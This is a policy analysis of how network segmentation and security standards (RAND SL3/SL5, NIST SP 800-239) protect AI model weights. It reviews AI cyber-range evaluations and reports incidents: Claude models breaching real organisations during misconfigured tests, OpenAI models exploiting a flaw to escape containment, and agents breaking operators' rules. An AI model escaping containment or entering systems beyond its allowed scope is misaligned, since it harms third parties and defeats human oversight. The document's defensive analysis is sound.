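In 2026, the best public evidence on how attackers move through a network came from tests of AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 hosts in four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model must find machines, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move from host to host, much as a weight thief would.

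In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did twice as well. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer later released its weights. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once.

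| Model | When reported (2026) | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |

Later models do better. The Decoder reports that AISI's July chart shows GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finishing the simulation. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* in September that the average success rate on a separate set of multi-step attacks had risen from 27% to 59%.

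Kimi K3's single success may matter more for defenders than its low rank suggests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. But anyone with enough hardware can run a model with public weights repeatedly, without a developer watching for misuse. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model completed the network.

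However, AISI states that these networks lack active defenders and defensive software, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off alerts. It therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The tests provide even less evidence about segmentation. The Last Ones has four subnets, and the boundaries between them did not stop the models, but AISI built the network with a chain of flaws leading to the database. A successful run shows that a model can find and follow a route through several segments, but not whether a careful operator would have left that route open. To test that, AISI would have to run the same models on the same hosts with different segmentation rules.

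### Tests with some defences

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) came closer to realistic conditions. It used eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts, of which 113 were decoys that led nowhere. Each network had three to seven subnets, with connections restricted so that an attacker had to take over one machine to reach the next. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had a simulated defender that reacted to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

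The researchers gave six AI systems only the address of an entry point. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks. With detailed hints about the flaws, this rose to 46.3%. The other five systems averaged between 6% and 15%. The best systems took over nearly everything in some networks but never got past the entry point in others.

The systems wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable flaw. In one network, they broke into an internal wiki but failed to search it properly for credentials, so they missed the route to the company's source code and the machines beyond. A more patient attacker would have found it. Operators should not count these weaknesses as part of the network's protection, because newer models may not share them.

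Defences had mixed results. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, some systems changed the file and quickly regained access. But the systems repeatedly set off honeypots (fake services that exist only to catch intruders) and left warnings in the logs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which said in March that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That judgement predates Mythos Preview and later models.

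Segmentation can make this noise much more useful. If an intruder on the example research host tries to connect to every other machine, a flat network allows all 1,029 attempts, and some of them may look like normal traffic. Under microsegmentation that refuses connections by default, 1,026 of the attempts fail and appear in the enforcement point's log. The defender could set an alarm to trigger after the first few failures. An attack graph does not show this benefit, which may be as important as the reduction in reachable machines.

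Segmentation only works if the alarms work, and a test on AISI's own systems gives reason to doubt that they do. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its research platform, which runs in Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. The attacking models started with an ordinary researcher's access, which makes this the closest public test to an intrusion on the example cluster's research hosts.

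The strongest models found a flaw in how the platform isolated its users. They could combine five steps to move to other researchers' workloads and read their data, without the victims doing anything. One model found this route for less than £150 in computing costs. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing, while a more advanced one with sensors on the hosts flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. AISI does not report how quickly staff could have acted on the alerts.

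The exercise shows that an organisation with considerable security expertise had an unnoticed flaw in an internal boundary, but one exercise on one platform cannot show how common such flaws are. AISI found and fixed the flaw before anyone reported an attack through it. Other operators could test their own boundaries in the same way for a modest sum.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. Cathedral develops AI tools for attack and defence, and was taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff first spent a few days trying to get in themselves, and its AI agents then took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software.

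The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic described the affected systems as a limited set used by its sales, human resources and IT teams, and said the agents did not access source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed off the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic took the affected services offline until their vendors confirmed fixes.

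The outcome is consistent with segmentation having protected the weights, but it is only weak evidence of that. No public account shows that the agents tried to reach the weights and failed. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so it may have stopped well before any boundary. The business software may also run on its vendors' servers, with no network connection to Anthropic's clusters. And the statement about what the agents did not reach comes from Anthropic, which accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose all of its activity.

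The case is much better evidence about the edge of the network. Each outside application that can read a company's messages or files adds arrows to the attack graph that a firewall map of the company's own machines would not include. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious, and said that connections to third-party applications remain a pressing problem across the industry. IT systems and internal messages are also good places to look for credentials, so access to them could have been the start of a longer route. To test this, Anthropic could place a dummy weight file behind the same protections as a real model and let testers try to reach it from the company's business systems.

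### Test machines that were online by mistake

In the other case, Anthropic's Claude models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a closed environment during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that helped run the tests knew the machines were online.

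The earliest incidents took place in April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the organisations had not detected the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them. In September Anthropic revealed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents.

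These incidents don't show how well a working boundary contains an AI attacker, because there was no working boundary. The models did not need an unknown flaw to get online. Axios contrasts this with an incident at OpenAI, in which models did exploit such a flaw to reach the internet. The OpenAI incident is more relevant to whether a carefully built segment would hold, because containment failed under attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes the company's incidents from one that AISI reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given a model internet access.

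No public account of these tests reports weights leaving Anthropic, and the environments were not built to protect weights. But the same mistake would matter just as much on a weight store. An operator's policy, diagram and contract could all describe a segment as isolated while the machines in it can reach the internet. An attack graph drawn from those documents would omit the most important connection, the one to the internet. According to Anthropic, the configuration error was in a third party's environment, which would have made it harder for the company to notice.

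The simplest safeguard is to test the isolation. Before each run, and at regular intervals on a permanent segment, a program inside can try to contact an outside server that the operator controls. If the server receives anything, the run stops. The test finds only the routes it tries, so besides an ordinary web connection, the program should try name lookups, software update services and the management network, which can all provide a way out. Recording any traffic that leaves the segment at the boundary device would catch some of the routes the test misses.

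## What do standards require, and what do AI developers disclose?

The most detailed rules for isolating model weights are voluntary proposals from researchers. In July 2026 Guo and Tomlinson concluded that AI data centres still lacked established standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. AI developers have mostly described their network defences in general terms, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

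### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights has five levels and comes from a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level is a set of measures that should stop one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
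| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur attacker might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. RAND intended its security levels as guidelines, so each developer has to decide which attackers it needs to stop.

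The measures range from basic off-the-shelf security at level 1 to advanced network isolation at level 5. RAND also listed seven priorities for developers. The two that directly concern the network are to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access, and to harden the interfaces through which weights could leave. In the example cluster, the first would remove a forgotten checkpoint from a research host but leave the copies on the 320 inference hosts, because the service needs them. In May 2024, RAND considered all seven priorities feasible within a year and found none of them in wide use.

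RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* shows more clearly which security levels involve network controls, although it covers research secrets rather than weights. On its parallel scale, levels 1 and 2 mostly extend ordinary company practice. Network segmentation appears at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work. If the same pattern holds for weights, segmentation alone would be enough only against criminals and insiders.

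The scale sorts attackers by their resources and expertise, which used to go together. AI is starting to change that, because a criminal group with a capable model gains some of the skill of a much larger organisation. AISI's tests also suggest that attempts are cheap. A developer that chose level 3 in 2024 to protect against criminals may therefore need stronger defences now.

### The SL3 standard

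RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, lists 262 controls for achieving level 3. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The list addresses 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects developers to be able to phase in the controls over six to 12 months.

Jair Aguirre of RAND had presented the standard a month earlier at a NIST workshop on AI data centre security, according to the agenda from NIST (2026). It is a RAND standard, not a NIST one. RAND started the work independently and paid for it from its own income and donations. The 262 controls give auditors something specific to check, which the five broad levels did not.

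Level 3 covers much of what an intruder on the example cluster's research hosts might do, such as stealing a storage token or moving to a neighbouring machine. It is a less adequate target for a developer worried about unknown flaws in DPU firmware, because an attacker who can find and exploit one is probably closer to level 4 or 5.

### The SL5 network

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to make level 5 security, the highest level, possible by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, dated March 2026 and updated in June, has 43 controls, also based on NIST's catalogue. It is shorter than RAND's SL3 list because it covers only what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff.

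The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project behind the standard as a collaboration with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Their participation suggests that the industry takes the idea seriously, but does not commit any company to building such a network.

The *Security Architecture Overview* describes a network inside a network. The outer one, the air-gapped SL5 Network, can include several data centres and a remote office if every site meets the full standard, including its rules for secure rooms. Those rules draw on the ones the US government uses for classified work.

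Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. If one device has a flaw, or its supplier has secretly weakened it, an eavesdropper still has to break the other. Both need at least level 3 certification under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. The project's *Open questions* include whether this is enough or these links need Type 1 equipment, which the NSA certifies for classified information.

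Inside the SL5 Network are the Weight Enclaves, which have stricter rules:

- Systems with direct access to the weights belong inside, including those for fine-tuning and for studying the model's internal workings.
- Each enclave is in a single facility.
- Enclave machines run only code that staff have tested and signed. This applies the deny-by-default principle to programs as well as connections.
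- Data can leave only under the bandwidth cap or on encrypted physical media.

AI models run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. An intruder who takes over one of these environments would still have to get through the enclave's boundary to reach the weights, and an intruder already inside the enclave would have to get the weights out without exceeding the cap.

An enclave can be very large, though. In the example cluster, the 600 training hosts, 320 inference hosts and 20 storage servers all have direct access to the weights. The ten management servers can send commands to those machines, so they would have to be inside too. That puts 950 of the 1,030 machines in the enclave and leaves only the 80 research hosts outside. The boundary would keep an intruder on a research host away from the model, but it would not stop an intruder on a machine inside the enclave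 from moving to the other 949, so microsegmentation and DPUs would still be useful there.

The operator could instead build several smaller enclaves, for example one for training and one for inference. Another open question in the project is whether these would need separate racks, rooms or buildings. The answer makes a big difference to cost and is much easier to settle before construction than afterwards.

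An air gap also does not keep out malicious data that staff carry across it. Developers that train large models have to import data constantly. The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. SL5 requires operators to hold new data in an isolated staging area until automated checks and human reviewers have approved it. The *Security Architecture Overview* acknowledges that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

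### The conflict with training across sites

The single-facility rule is hard to reconcile with how developers now train some of their largest models. Guo and Tomlinson explain that one data centre may not have enough space, power or cooling for a very large training run, so developers spread the run over several. They cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together in nearly real time.

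Under SL5, each of these data centres would be a separate enclave, and everything they exchanged would count towards the cap. The two encryption devices protect against someone who taps the cable, which is one of the threats that Guo and Tomlinson raise. Only the cap helps against an intruder inside an enclave who uses the link to send the weights out.

A faster link would defeat the purpose of the cap. In ordinary training, each site computes a change for every parameter in the model, so a full set of changes is about as large as the model itself. A link that can send a full set every few seconds can also send the whole model in that time.

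Suppose the operator of the example cluster moves half of the training hosts to a second site. Each set of changes is 1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, and sending one set would take 93 days under a cap of 1 Mb/s. A courier with a box of encrypted drives could perhaps make one exchange a day, but a job that combines its results every 20 seconds needs 4,320 exchanges a day.

The two sites would therefore have to train separately for long periods and combine their results occasionally. The *Security Architecture Overview* mentions a daily exchange on physical media for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning might suit infrequent exchanges better than other kinds of training, because the hosts spend much of their time producing attempts, which requires no contact with the other site. But a model that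 goes a day without an update learns from increasingly outdated attempts. The standard's developers list the whole problem as a key open question.

Until someone solves this problem, an AI developer that wants SL5 protection for its most valuable model probably has to train it in one place. The developer would therefore have to decide where to build and how much power to buy years before training begins.

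### What NIST's draft says about zero trust

NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239 is much less specific than SL5 and has only a few paragraphs on zero trust. In that section, Guo and Tomlinson explain that firewalls and virtual private networks often fail against insiders, stolen credentials and supply-chain tampering. They recommend combining zero trust with two hardware protections: confidential computing and a root of trust (a tamper-resistant component that checks software before it runs).

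This is sound advice, but it does not cover how small to make a segment, where to put an enforcement point or what to do about the GPU fabric. The draft does not mention microsegmentation or DPUs. Its claim that a zero-trust approach prevents an attacker from stealing the model "even if one component is compromised" is too strong. That may be true of a research host with no weights, but it is false for an inference host with a full copy in its GPU memory, unless confidential computing or another measure protects that copy.

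Guo and Tomlinson make more practical suggestions elsewhere in the draft, including rate limits on incoming and outgoing gateways at high-security sites. They treat the AI gateway as a chokepoint that needs close monitoring wherever it runs, and they want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into production. An operator could also require approval for changes to the rules that protect the weight store.

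The draft is general partly by design. It is a threat analysis meant as a basis for later guidelines, and it covers only the computing environment. NIST is dealing with buildings, power systems, suppliers and staff separately. The draft responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

The comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and no revised or final version appears to have followed by early December. Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on the controls that NIST has already adapted for scientific supercomputers. At the July workshop, Tomlinson also presented a framework for an AI data centre security standard from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI.

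*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October, gives more specific network advice. This separate document covers AI agents that break their operators' rules without anyone telling them to. It advises organisations to limit agents to a strict list of network destinations where possible, to send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and to find and restrict any channel that an agent could use to copy model weights or run a model unobserved.

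The three agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. This assumption is useful for segmentation generally, because a human intruder can exploit a forgotten firewall rule just as an agent can. But an agent under test may already have legitimate access to a machine inside the cluster, so the operator has to get the internal boundaries right from the start.

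### Gaps in the older standards

Without a dedicated standard, operators have to adapt general ones. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the needs of AI training clusters with widely used standards such as NIST's control catalogue, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. It concluded that many of their controls remain essential, but that they were not designed for AI training.

The standards are mostly written as if the important boundary were between the data centre and the outside world. But most traffic in a training cluster stays inside it and moves too fast for many ordinary inspection tools. Isolating a suspicious host is also more expensive there, because it can stop a training run.

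The foundation counts DPUs among the components that enlarge the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It adds that AI operators have few hardware suppliers, so they have little power to demand better security. The flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in July 2026 support this concern. Even so, a DPU is usually worthwhile for an operator that would otherwise rely on the host's firewall.

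The foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where GPU fabrics and management networks need different ones. It also wants operators to protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems. RAND and the SL5 project chose the same starting point, so a developer can work towards either set of recommendations without abandoning the controls it already has. But the foundation's analysis covers only training centres with one owner and one user, so it leaves out the rented inference hosts that hold many of the most exposed copies of weights.

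A specification from ETSI, a European standards body, applies more directly to shared hardware. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the specification calls for GPUs and similar chips to keep their users' work separate and prohibits remote access to root-level accounts. The prohibition would stop an attacker from logging in to the next machine with a stolen root password, one of the simplest kinds of lateral movement, but not from exploiting a software flaw.

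Some of these voluntary documents may become contract requirements. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that US government contracts already require companies to follow earlier NIST publications, and expects that the final version of SP 800-239 could be added. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require large AI developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This duty is broad, so the developer or, after a theft, a court must still decide what network design it requires.

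### What developers have disclosed

Developers can promise to isolate their weights, describe their existing controls, or have outsiders test those controls. These are very different kinds of evidence, and most of what developers have published describes existing controls.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections lists measures besides egress limits, including control over the software on staff computers, formal procedures for changing systems, and two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Two-party authorisation is particularly useful against lateral movement, because an intruder who steals one administrator's credentials still needs someone else to approve sensitive actions.

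ASL-3, Anthropic's own security tier, is meant to protect against non-state attackers, much like RAND's level 3. Anthropic's policy for the tier excluded from its scope about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. Companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, so this admission is probably the most reliable part of Anthropic's disclosures.

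Anthropic's plan to isolate its inference systems is closer to a commitment, but it has no firm date, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept to it.

OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute unreleased weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft, and that other organisations could use its most capable models only through an online interface, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Segmentation in OpenAI's own network would not have protected any copies in Microsoft's, so both companies' defences mattered. These arrangements may have changed since then. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI described model security as a main priority and said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools, but this description is general enough to fit almost any network.

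Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, used RAND's scale to set security targets. It described the company's starting point as industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication and basic access restrictions, and set the next step at approximately RAND's level 3. These targets gave outsiders a benchmark, but they don't show whether the company has met it.

These statements describe policies and types of control without identifying the equipment that enforces them, so outsiders can't tell from them whether developers use DPUs to protect weights. They also omit details that would help an outsider judge a segmented network, such as how many machines can reach the weight store or whether a compromised host could change its own network rules. Publishing a full network map would help attackers, but a developer could safely publish the results of an independent test.

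The closest thing to an outside assessment is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* summarizes the report's main finding that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. The Financial Times cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither fully meets level 3.

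The rating is plausible because it fits Anthropic's own account of its weaknesses, but it reveals little about segmentation. A company can miss level 3 because of weak staff vetting or because its network leaves an open path to the weights, and the rating doesn't show which. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems so they can assess model capabilities and safeguards. If that access included network tests, outsiders could start to tell how well a developer's network protects the weights.

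### Would developers accept strict isolation?

The case for strict isolation is strongest for weights that few people need to access. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators could already build level 5 sites for running models with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. With a diode on the incoming line, an intruder inside could not use that line to send anything out. Users still need replies, so the site must also have an outgoing line, where the operator would have to concentrate its checks.

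RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the sites unsuitable for general use. Each of these restrictions would make it hard to run a public service that gets new features every week.

Tighter security would also make research harder. Rosen says that better protection would require developers to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten supply-chain controls and restrict staff access, and Mehta reports that this could slow the development of models. For example, researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights, so SL5 requires each new version of their code to be tested and signed. If that takes two hours, a researcher who now tries ten versions a day would get through four.

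How much this matters depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest competitor, whose pace stays the same. If isolation slows the leader's research by 10%, the competitor catches up in five years; if it slows it by 50%, the competitor catches up in one. Theft of the weights could immediately wipe out much of the lead, so a 10% slowdown seems worth accepting for a large reduction in that risk, while a 50% slowdown probably isn't. Publishing what Anthropic has learned from its prototypes about the effect on its staff would do more to settle the argument than another list of controls.

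Sceptics also doubt that developers would adopt such rules or that the rules would work. A state that made one company's weights a top priority could recruit employees or tamper with equipment before delivery, and an air gap alone stops neither. But isolation leaves many fewer organisations able to attempt a theft, because it removes the remote routes, which are cheaper and safer for the attacker, and forces a thief to recruit insiders or gain physical access.

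Anthropic's plans moved so far toward isolation between May and October 2026 that the prediction that nobody will adopt it already looks too pessimistic. Competition is harder to overcome, because a company that isolates its research when its rivals don't is the only one delayed. A legal requirement would also slow the other developers it covers, but not foreign competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, favours requiring the labs to do much more. Rosen wants the government to contribute as well, with classified threat assessments and specialist help.

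Developers could also isolate their systems in stages, starting with stored checkpoints and finished models that are not in use, because cutting these off disrupts few people's work. They could then isolate the training hosts for the most valuable model, if the whole run fits in one data centre. Public inference would have to stay connected, and would still rely on segmentation, egress caps and confidential computing.
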